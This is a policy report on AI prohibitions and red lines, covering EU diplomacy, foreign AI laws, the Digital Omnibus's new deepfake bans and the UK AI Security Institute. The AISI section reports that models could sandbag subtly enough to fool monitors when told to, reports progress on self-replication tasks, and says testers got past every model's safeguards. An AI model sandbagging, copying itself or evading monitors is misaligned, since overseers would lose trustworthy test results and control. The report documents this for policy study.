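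MEPs also wanted the EU to defend its model as an international standard and the AI Act as a "benchmark" that would help align "transparency and safety standards". They did not mention Article 5. They acknowledged that AI could serve mass surveillance, which would raise "profound ethical and human rights concerns", but did not ask trading partners to ban this use. The only ban they cited was the one the UN Secretary-General had called for on lethal autonomous weapons.

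MEPs' most relevant request was that the Commission seek a "global minimum floor of protections" covering the gravest risks, while a coalition of like-minded countries moved faster towards higher standards. They did not specify what the floor should contain. It could consist of red lines, since rival governments can accept a short list of prohibitions more easily than a full regulatory system, or of testing and reporting duties. In the same resolution, MEPs warned that premature or excessive regulation could harm innovation.

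MEPs suggested three starting points for minimum international standards: the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's AI principles, and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. All three are voluntary, but the UNESCO text contains something close to a red line. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines point out that it rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted it in 2021. By endorsing UNESCO's framework, MEPs indirectly promoted the EU's ban on social scoring without mentioning that the EU had banned it.

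### At the UN and the G7

The EU had its largest audience in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Representatives of more than 170 countries attended, with over 4,200 participants in all, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). (The EEAS is the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service.)

The campaigners had hoped that this meeting would produce red lines. The organisers of the Global Call had proposed a worldwide consultation to define clear and verifiable limits, with the results to be included in an outcome document at Geneva. Just before the meeting, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) announced that the human rights group would call there for bans on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights.

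Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, spoke for the EU and its member states. The text of his speech, the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), does not propose a ban or mention red lines. He told the meeting that EU law "only intervenes where the risk is too high or unacceptable". "Unacceptable risk" is the Commission's usual label for the practices in Article 5, so he did allude to the bans, but he did so to reassure the audience that the EU interferes very little. He did not say which practices the EU prohibits or suggest that others prohibit them too.

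Viola was more direct about frontier AI, which he said was reaching capabilities that had been unimaginable months or even weeks earlier. He warned that people could use AI to probe power grids for weaknesses and manipulate or exploit children. His remedies were an independent scientific panel, "timely information-sharing" and preparation across borders. For him, success in Geneva would mean a clearer picture of the opportunities and challenges, and a willingness to keep working together.

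| Text | Prohibitions | Red lines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Digital Strategy, June 2025 (main text) | Mentions none for AI | No mention | No mention of dangerous abilities or behaviour |
| European Parliament resolution on AI and trade, May 2026 | Cites only the UN call for a ban on autonomous weapons | No mention; asks for a "global minimum floor of protections" | Refers to cross-border challenges from "advanced AI systems" |
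| EU statement in Geneva, July 2026 | Refers to "unacceptable" risk but names no banned practice | No mention | Describes rapidly growing capabilities; asks for information-sharing |

There are reasonable excuses for the Geneva speech. Viola had to use language that 27 governments could support, and lecturing other countries on the AI Act might have annoyed those that suspect the EU of exporting its regulations. A first meeting of nearly all the world's governments is also a difficult place to open negotiations on a ban. Still, Viola could easily have mentioned social scoring, since those governments had already accepted the principle at UNESCO.

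Some UN and G7 texts came closer to prohibition, though the EU was not mainly responsible for them. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution calling on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The resolution is not binding and does not name any such systems.

The G7's guiding principles for advanced AI, published in October 2023 under the Hiroshima process, are similar. They describe some conduct as "not acceptable", including developing or deploying systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to human rights. The EU, which takes part in the G7, endorsed them. Unlike Article 5, the principles cover development as well as use, but they are voluntary and so broad that a developer could hardly tell when it had breached them.

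The organisers of the Global Call saw the G7 as a natural base for a coalition of willing states, and France, which held the presidency in 2026, had named AI safety as a priority. In September Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the EU was working on a "blueprint" and discussing it with G7 partners (Axios, 2026). By then the EU's main focus had shifted from the Article 5 bans to frontier models.

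### The Commission and the Global Call

The Global Call concerned the EU directly, because its organisers cite the AI Act's "unacceptable risk" category as proof that red lines already exist. Their account of the months after the launch mentions no official reply from the Commission, although the Commission may have replied privately.

The Commission's replies to other appeals give some idea of what it might have said. Two weeks before the launch, it answered a petition that defended EU digital law and asked the EU to set common AI standards with as many countries as possible. The reply, in a European Parliament document, began by welcoming the petitioners' support for the EU's regulations. When Pope Leo XIV called for stricter rules on AI in an encyclical published in May 2026, the Commission responded that it had already acted on the appeal by starting to amend the AI Act, according to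 Dell'Omodarme (2026).

A similar answer would not have satisfied the people behind the Global Call, who wanted the EU to help negotiate bans with other countries. Armangau reported at the launch that they welcomed the EU's legislation but warned that a patchwork of national and EU rules could not control a technology that crosses borders. They also wanted an independent body to oversee the limits. The AI Act shows only that a large market can adopt bans. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" frontier models (Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)), but she was talking about the speed of development and was not replying to the campaign.

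### Foreign laws with and without bans

Several countries have written AI laws or bills since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Some of these texts list prohibited practices that closely resemble those in Article 5 of the Act.

Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill sorts systems by risk and prohibits those with "excessive" risk. The banned purposes include manipulating people in ways that harm them, exploiting their vulnerabilities, and predicting crime from someone's personality or past behaviour. The bill also bans live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for the police. All of these bans have counterparts in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

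The Brazilian drafters appear to have used an early version of the EU's law. Their ban on social scoring covers only public authorities, as the Commission's 2021 proposal did, whereas the final AI Act also covers companies. But their exceptions for live facial recognition include carrying out arrest warrants, which is wider than the EU's list of serious crimes, and they added a ban on autonomous weapons, which the AI Act does not cover.

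Kazakhstan's AI law, which the president signed in November 2025, is closer to the final text of Article 5. It prohibits subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, and sorting people by their biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or political opinions. It also prohibits systems that detect people's emotions without their consent. The EU bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, but consent doesn't lift the ban there. An employee who consents in order to keep a job could therefore lose protection in Kazakhstan but not in the EU.

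Kazakhstan's law also allows exceptions to some of its bans where other legislation provides for them. How well those bans work depends heavily on who writes that legislation and whether the courts are independent, so two countries with nearly the same list of bans can offer very different levels of protection.

Vietnam followed the EU less closely. An early draft of its AI law had a category of "unacceptable" risk, as in the EU, but the version that the National Assembly passed in December 2025 dropped the category and listed prohibited acts instead. Both Vietnam and the EU prohibit exploiting vulnerable groups. Other Vietnamese bans, such as the one on fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order, reflect domestic concerns.

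South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it prohibits no AI practices. The law places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, in areas such as healthcare and hiring, and on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Both rules resemble parts of the AI Act. South Korean legislators evidently thought they could regulate AI by risk without banning any use of it.

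The best evidence of the EU's influence on bans drafted elsewhere is their wording. Many legislators might independently decide to ban manipulation, but a list that combines subliminal techniques, social scoring and biometric sorting is unlikely to be a coincidence. Kazakhstan very probably borrowed from Article 5, and Brazil probably did too, with more changes. The evidence is weaker for Vietnam. A ban on social scoring proves little on its own, since a government could have taken it from UNESCO's recommendation.

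There is much less evidence that EU diplomacy caused the borrowing. South Korea has one of the EU's closest digital partnerships but no bans, while Brazil has only a digital dialogue but a substantial list of bans. The 2025 strategy lists no digital partnership or dialogue with Kazakhstan or Vietnam. These countries are too few to show that partnerships make no difference, but the facts fit a simpler explanation. The AI Act was public, detailed and early, so officials who needed a model for their own law could use it without encouragement from Brussels.

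The EU also competes with other countries as a model for AI rules. Vanhoonacker and colleagues note that China and Russia promote approaches that put national sovereignty ahead of human rights. A legislature can combine these models, taking a list of bans from the EU and broad exceptions for the state from elsewhere.

Foreign legislators who copied Article 5 also copied its focus on how people use AI. Vietnam's law comes closest to addressing a model that escapes control, because it prohibits obstructing or disabling the mechanisms humans use to supervise an AI system. But since the rule governs people, it would apply to an engineer who switched off the monitoring and not to a model that did so unprompted.

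## The EU's competitiveness turn and its AI bans, 2024–2026

While other countries were borrowing from Article 5, many European politicians had come to see the AI Act as a burden on business. Between September 2024 and July 2026, the EU abandoned a proposed AI liability law, delayed the Act's largest set of duties and softened several others. But it kept all eight original bans and added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

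### Draghi's case against the rulebook

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report on Europe's weak growth that Ursula von der Leyen had requested. According to the report, only 11% of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75% by 2030. Of the foundation models developed since 2017, 73% came from the United States and 15% from China.

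Draghi blamed several things, including energy prices and a shortage of investment. According to Lawfare's summary, he also complained that the EU had about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators, and that many of the laws dictate how companies must work to prevent harms that may never happen. He called the aims of the AI Act praiseworthy but warned that its complexity and its overlaps with data protection law could hold back European developers (heise online, *Draghi competition report*). He also said "we are killing our companies" in a remark about the same two laws (ANSA, 2024).

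Draghi did not attack the bans, although an objection to precautionary rules could easily extend to red lines, which are precautionary by design. In a speech a year later (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025), he said that the first rules, including the ban on "unacceptable-risk" systems, had "landed without major complications". He wanted to pause the next stage, the duties for high-risk systems, until the EU better understood the drawbacks.

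Draghi also wanted regulators to judge models after release, by "their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". This is hard to reconcile with a capability limit, which has to stop a dangerous model before release. The two might be compatible if a laboratory test counts as demonstrating a risk, but Draghi did not specify whether it does.

### New money and an abandoned liability law

The Commission took up much of this agenda. According to the European Commission's *One year after Draghi report* (2025), von der Leyen called Draghi's report a roadmap for action. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, she announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private money for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. Draghi said that by September the EU was planning at least five, each with more than 100,000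 advanced chips.

On the day of her announcement, the Commission also adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. If an employer's software rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, ordinary fault-based rules may require her to prove that a company did something wrong and that this caused her loss, while the company holds the evidence. The directive would have let a court order the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presume the causal link.

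The Commission's stated reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap because it treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but would not help the rejected applicant.

Withdrawing the liability proposal removed a possible deterrent, since people harmed by a banned practice could probably have used its rules to seek compensation. The withdrawal did not remove a red line, because the proposal prohibited nothing.

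### The calls to stop the clock

In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including the heads of the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In September, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025) described a growing movement to "stop the clock", which Sweden's prime minister had joined in June. On 18 November France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules, and the next day the Commission proposed a longer one.

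The US government also put pressure on the EU. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and American officials lobbied against the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital laws hurt US companies. The EU was in a weak position to resist. Draghi noted that some had cited Europe's reliance on American defence as a reason for accepting a trade deal "largely on American terms". The Commission's Henna Virkkunen denied that US pressure had caused the change on AI.

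The EU's changes give her denial some support. The Code and the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, stayed in place. The main delay was to the high-risk rules, which European manufacturers had campaigned against and France and Germany wanted to postpone. Domestic pressure explains this at least as well as American pressure, though US companies also benefit from the delay.

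### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would amend several others at once. It mainly targeted the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or support police investigations. Suppliers of these systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

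The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready in time, and some member states had not set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The Commission therefore wanted the duties to start only once standards or other guidance were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028.

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Five days later the Parliament's committees backed theirs by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, Dell'Omodarme reported. Both turned the final deadlines into fixed start dates, which gave companies certainty but meant the duties would not begin earlier if the standards were ready sooner. They also rejected some of the Commission's cuts.

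Negotiators missed their late-April target because they disagreed about AI in products that are already covered by their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July (A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)), six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

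The table compares the Commission's proposal with the final text, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). The proposal column draws partly on a comparison by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

| Rule | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (due August 2026) | Start depends on standards; December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
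| High-risk AI in regulated products (due August 2027) | Start depends on standards; August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Public registration of systems that suppliers judge not to be high-risk | Abolish | Kept, with a shorter form |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Allow where "necessary", for all AI systems | Allowed where "strictly necessary", for all AI systems |
| Duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Replace with a task for governments | Kept, but companies need only support learning |
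| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | Delay to February 2027 | Delayed to 2 December 2026 |
| Prohibited practices in Article 5 | No change | Two added, none removed |

The delay will still have effects after the new deadlines, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model if the supplier lawfully sold at least one before the deadline. A company that launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Under the old timetable, the company would have had to meet them from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not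 changed.

### Simplification or deregulation?

The European Commission presented the changes as simplification, promising in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) easier implementation for businesses with the same benefits for society and safety. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who led the work for the Parliament's civil liberties committee, said the law extended some timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture". His co-rapporteur Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, was franker. "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act," she told entrepreneurs in a speech that the European Parliament quotes.

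Before the Commission published its wider digital package in November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions warned that it could become the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of their anger was about the proposed changes to data protection, which are in a separate bill. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, observed that the omnibus laws had become much more than a technocratic process.

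*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the Act, objects to the summary that the EU "delayed" its AI law. It counts two new bans and says that nothing already in force was rolled back. The second claim is slightly too generous, because the staff training duty had applied since February 2025 and the new version no longer requires companies to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

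The shorter registration form is a simplification, but the 16-month delay is not, because the high-risk requirements will be just as complicated when they take effect. The delay had a practical justification, since companies would have struggled to apply the rules without standards. But someone a hiring tool wrongly rejects in 2027 will have less protection than the 2024 law promised.

EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), a free-market critique published before the Omnibus, accused the EU of deregulating and re-regulating at the same time. The final law fit that description, since it added bans that were not in the Commission's proposal.

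### The Grok scandal

"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude image, had been spreading for years. They became a major political issue at the turn of 2026, when users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 depictions of child sexual abuse, according to Dell'Omodarme. About 50 MEPs asked the Commission to ban such apps (European Newsroom).

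Virkkunen told the Parliament in January that the feature was "unacceptable" and that the Commission had asked X to remove it. But she wanted to rely on existing law, and in a written answer to four MEPs, reported in Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, she cited the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to manage the risks of their services. At least one member state seems to have shared her doubts, warning in comments on the Council of the EU's draft (2026) against duplicating existing rules.

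MEPs thought the existing rules left a gap. According to Euronews (2026), EU law had treated deepfakes mainly as breaches of privacy or transparency, and McNamara saw the Omnibus as a chance to address them directly. The Digital Services Act could put pressure on X, but it was not designed to outlaw small websites that sold only fake nudes. By March, both the Parliament and the Council had included a ban in their negotiating positions.

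### What the new bans prohibit

The first addition to Article 5 bans AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to that material. The ban does not cover cartoons, images of invented people, or edits that leave the level of nudity unchanged, such as adjusting the brightness.

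The second covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images, regardless of consent. National law can still allow police to use such systems in investigations, and testers may try to produce the material to check that a system complies.

A supplier breaks either ban in one of two situations:

- It intends its system to produce the prohibited material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the supplier has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

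Suppose a company sells a general photo editor that refuses requests containing the word "nude", but users soon find that asking for "transparent clothing" produces nudes from most photographs. The company did not intend this, but it could have foreseen it, and anyone can repeat it. Unless the company adds better filters and responds to reports of misuse, it is probably breaking the law. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that if the editor produces nudes only after someone has downloaded and retrained the model, that person becomes responsible for the new version. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, had warned against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable abuse by others.

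Users violate the AI Act's ban only if they intend to make the prohibited material. Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for that purpose, but the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would therefore probably be liable only under criminal law, if at all, while the app's supplier would be subject to the AI Act.

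McNamara told AFP that the EU had "drawn a red line" (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). That description fits the rule for apps built to undress people without their consent, because no commercial benefit can justify selling one. For general image tools, the rule is closer to a duty to install safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are enough if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse, so a tool that occasionally fails can remain on sale.

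The second situation also differs from the original bans in a way that matters for frontier AI. Those bans depend largely on how a system is used, whereas this one can make releasing a system unlawful because of what it can do, even if its supplier has a legitimate purpose. The preamble specifies that companies may still develop the ability to generate images, so the rule does not restrict research, but it does place a conditional limit on the capabilities of systems they release.

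Legislators could use the same structure for other dangers, for instance by prohibiting the release of a model without adequate safeguards if self-copying to outside servers was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. But most dangerous abilities are harder to recognise than a nude image. Lewis Silkin's comparison of the March positions lists no proposal of this kind from either the Council or the Parliament.

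### Enforcement from December 2026

The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over four months after the Omnibus entered into force. They carry the same maximum fine as the older bans. Stanciuc reports that on the same day the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reached people through their services. Draft guidelines on the bans were open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll (2026), so companies had to comply before they knew how the Commission would interpret phrases like "reasonable and adequate".

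National authorities will police most of the nudification apps, and some authorities are not ready. In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Belgium's parliament had not yet scheduled a vote on the necessary law.

The Omnibus was meant to reduce burdens on business, but it also gives the Commission's AI Office more power over the largest AI companies. The office has sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, and for systems whose supplier belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. It can inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates.

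### Did the bans survive because they were cheap?

The competitiveness turn clearly made the EU less willing to impose broad compliance duties, but its effect on prohibitions is less clear. No institution's position included repealing any of the eight original bans, and the duties for general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule in August 2026. The final vote does not show how the turn affected support for prohibitions, because MEPs had to accept or reject the delay and the new bans together.

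A plausible explanation is that the prohibitions cost European industry very little. Hardly any large European company makes money from social scoring or nudification. The duties on high-risk systems, by contrast, affect banks, employers and manufacturers, many of which have influence with national governments. Draghi's account fits this explanation, since he saw no major complications in the bans and asked for a pause only on rules whose compliance costs were still to come.

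Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already blocked requests for nude images of real people, although users can get round the filters. When the ban could have covered general image tools like these, legislators asked for reasonable safeguards and left the products on the market. In the preamble, they cite this restraint as one reason why the ban's interference with the freedom to do business is proportionate.

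Cost cannot be the whole explanation. The original bans had applied since February 2025, so there was no approaching deadline to postpone, and few politicians would want to defend legalising social scoring. The new bans also carried a diplomatic risk, because the best-known offender, Grok, belonged to Elon Musk and the US government was already hostile to European regulation of American platforms. Public outrage over Grok evidently outweighed that risk.

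A harder test would be a limit that kept a commercially valuable model off the market. A possible candidate appeared during the Omnibus talks, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model for fear that hackers would exploit it. AFP reported on the day of the deal that the Commission had met the company several times but had not obtained access to the model. A spokesperson said the AI Office would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. Thirty MEPs wrote to the Commission that week, asking it to revise the EU's cybersecurity rules.

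## The UK's move from AI safety to AI security, 2025–2026

Ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The leaders' declaration from Paris set no thresholds. It focused mainly on inclusivity and sustainability, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. About 60 countries and the EU signed it, but the UK and the United States refused.

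### The refusal in Paris

British ministers gave two reasons for not signing the declaration. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said in a Hansard answer on 26 February that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions about national security. Another minister repeated both points almost word for word in a letter to a peer in July (Twycross, 2025). Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said in a Hansard answer that the UK had tried to agree wording that balanced opportunity with security, but had not succeeded on every part of the text. The UK did sign other summit agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on jobs.

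The UK's complaint about security is fair if the declaration was mostly about inclusion and sustainability. Its complaint about governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK had championed, was hardly clearer about who should govern AI or how. None of the three ministers disclosed what wording the UK had wanted. It might have asked for firm limits on dangerous models, or only for an added paragraph on terrorism and hacking.

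The refusal put the UK alongside the United States, whose vice-president had used the summit to attack excessive regulation. Officially, British ministers had a different objection, that the text was too weak on security.

### A new name for AISI

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the change in a written statement on 24 February, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

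Kyle expanded AISI's work on crime and defence. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study AI-assisted crime, and he named fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes that concerned him. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. He wanted AISI to test models from any country, whether or not the developer had published the weights.

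Bias and freedom of speech were outside AISI's remit. Kyle said that its work did not centre on them and that other parts of his department dealt with discrimination. He presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. That is mostly right, although when ministers founded AISI in 2023, their plan for testing effects on society included discrimination. After the renaming, AISI continued to study other effects on society, including how well models persuade people and how many people turn to them for emotional support.

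Work on loss of control also continued. Kyle cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The House of Lords Library describes two AISI teams in this area. The control team designs ways to stop a model from undermining its operators, for example by having people check actions an automatic monitor flags as suspicious. The alignment team funds research on getting models to do what humans intend, and the government put up to £15 million into a grant programme for this research. The government also commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study emergency responses to loss of control. RAND's July 2025 report recommended that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect loss of control.

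In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, named AI systems that may evade human control as a potential future threat. That December Kanishka Narayan, who had succeeded Clark as AI minister, told MPs that AISI focused on risks with serious security implications. According to Hansard, his two examples were chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed the prospect of AISI examining the use of frontier AI in defence, where she saw serious risks from hacking and leaked data. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted the evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships, which would be difficult for AISI because it relies on those partnerships for access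 to the models.

### What the tests have found

AISI published its first overview of its results on 18 December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 systems. Its staff found rapid progress in nearly everything they tested:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% on average, 2025 |
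| Software tasks that take a human expert over an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | About 40% below the experts, 2022 | About 60% above them, 2025 |
| Selected self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

AISI also asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible procedure, compared with those who had only the internet.

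Safeguards had improved, though unevenly. Expert testers needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer forbidden questions about biological weapons, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards were not noticeably harder to bypass on more capable models, and their strength seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the developer had put into them.

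The self-replication tasks come closest to the red lines that campaigners want. AISI built 20 of them, covering every stage from obtaining the model's weights to keeping a copy running. In one task the model has to pass an identity check for a financial service, and in another it has to buy time on a cloud provider's computers. The figures in the table come from 11 of these tasks. The best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The tasks were simpler than real self-replication would be, and AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to.

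AISI also looked for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Some models could do this when instructed, subtly enough to fool automatic monitors, and the detection methods became less accurate when AISI tried them on a larger model with a more complex task. AISI had not detected a model sandbagging without being instructed to. If one did, a low score would no longer be reassuring, which would undermine a policy built on testing.

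In AISI's 2025 tests, models struggled with realistic multi-step attacks. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, according to *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to frontier development. In October 2026, AISI researchers reported that removing dangerous material from the training data worked as a safeguard for biological models with published weights, but that someone might be able to undo it by retraining the model.

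Lord Leong, speaking for the government in the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, described this work as testing "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception". The transcript is in *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Leong said AISI had run more than 30 such tests in the previous couple of months, but he appears to have garbled AISI's count of more than 30 models over two years.

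His use of "red lines" is more misleading than his arithmetic. Success on AISI's self-replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60%, but British law would not have kept a model off the market at any score.

### The network of institutes

AISI also works with its counterparts abroad through a network that grew out of the Seoul summit. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By December 2025, when the UK became its co-ordinator, it too had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, told the Lords in January 2026 that the network brought together ten countries. She listed the United States, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore among the participants, along with the EU.

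The network's members develop methods for testing AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several institutes, including the American one, already use AISI's testing software. This helps lay the groundwork for an agreement on limits, because governments cannot enforce the same capability limit if they measure the capability differently. But ministers have described the network's purpose as improving the science of evaluation, and it has no authority to decide which results are unacceptable.

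### Access by consent

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. It doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public, but by then anyone can download it. It depends on developers' goodwill and non-binding agreements to test the leading American models before release. By January 2026 the government had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere.

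For a long time this worked better than critics had expected. In May 2026 Narayan told the House of Commons that AISI was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Mythos (Westminster Brief). The European Commission still had no access to Mythos that month. Developers had some reason to cooperate, because AISI found weaknesses they could fix.

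The arrangement failed temporarily in September 2026, when the White House asked American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take it for granted.

In January 2025 the government said it intended to make AISI a statutory body and would consult on legislation. A year later it had still not done so, and Lord Tarassenko asked for a consultation that would also cover whether to compel companies to open their models for testing. In the Commons in May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing had not prevented the Grok scandal, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that many of Grok's sexualised images were already illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy".

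A right of access would free AISI from relying on company executives' willingness to cooperate, but it would be a smaller improvement than its supporters sometimes suggest. In Dodds's example, a tester with a legal right to examine Grok could not have stopped its release without a further power to block it.

A British law would also be awkward to use against a Californian developer whose own government had told it to wait. The UK could ban the model from sale until AISI had seen it, but the government would be reluctant to do so because it wants British companies to use the best models available. The threat of a ban would be much stronger if the EU, with its larger market, made the same demand.

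Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. It could, for example, help British testing companies grow or lead research on verification, meaning ways to check what a developer or a country is really doing with its AI. Verification is one of the harder problems for any treaty on red lines, and a country that is neither the United States nor China might be a good place to work on it.

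### The bill that did not arrive

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Its first King's Speech, that July, was already more cautious. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, recalls. The House of Lords Library and the parliamentary record show what happened next:

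- In March 2025 Clark said the government was refining its proposals and would consult "in due course".
- In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had shelved a short bill planned for that parliamentary session and would bring a more comprehensive one in the next.
- In July 2025 a minister told the Lords that a consultation was in preparation, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, and Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition" to legislate.
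- In December 2025 Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, told MPs she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".
- On 13 May 2026 the King's Speech set out the government's programme for the new session. It had 37 bills, none of them an AI bill.

By January 2026 ministers were arguing that a single AI law would be unworkable. Leong told the Lords that he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one bill, because "we may miss something". He also said the government had yet to work out whether to regulate the models, the data or the infrastructure. These are reasonable objections to a British version of the EU's AI Act, but the manifesto had promised only rules for a handful of companies, which would not need to cover everything.

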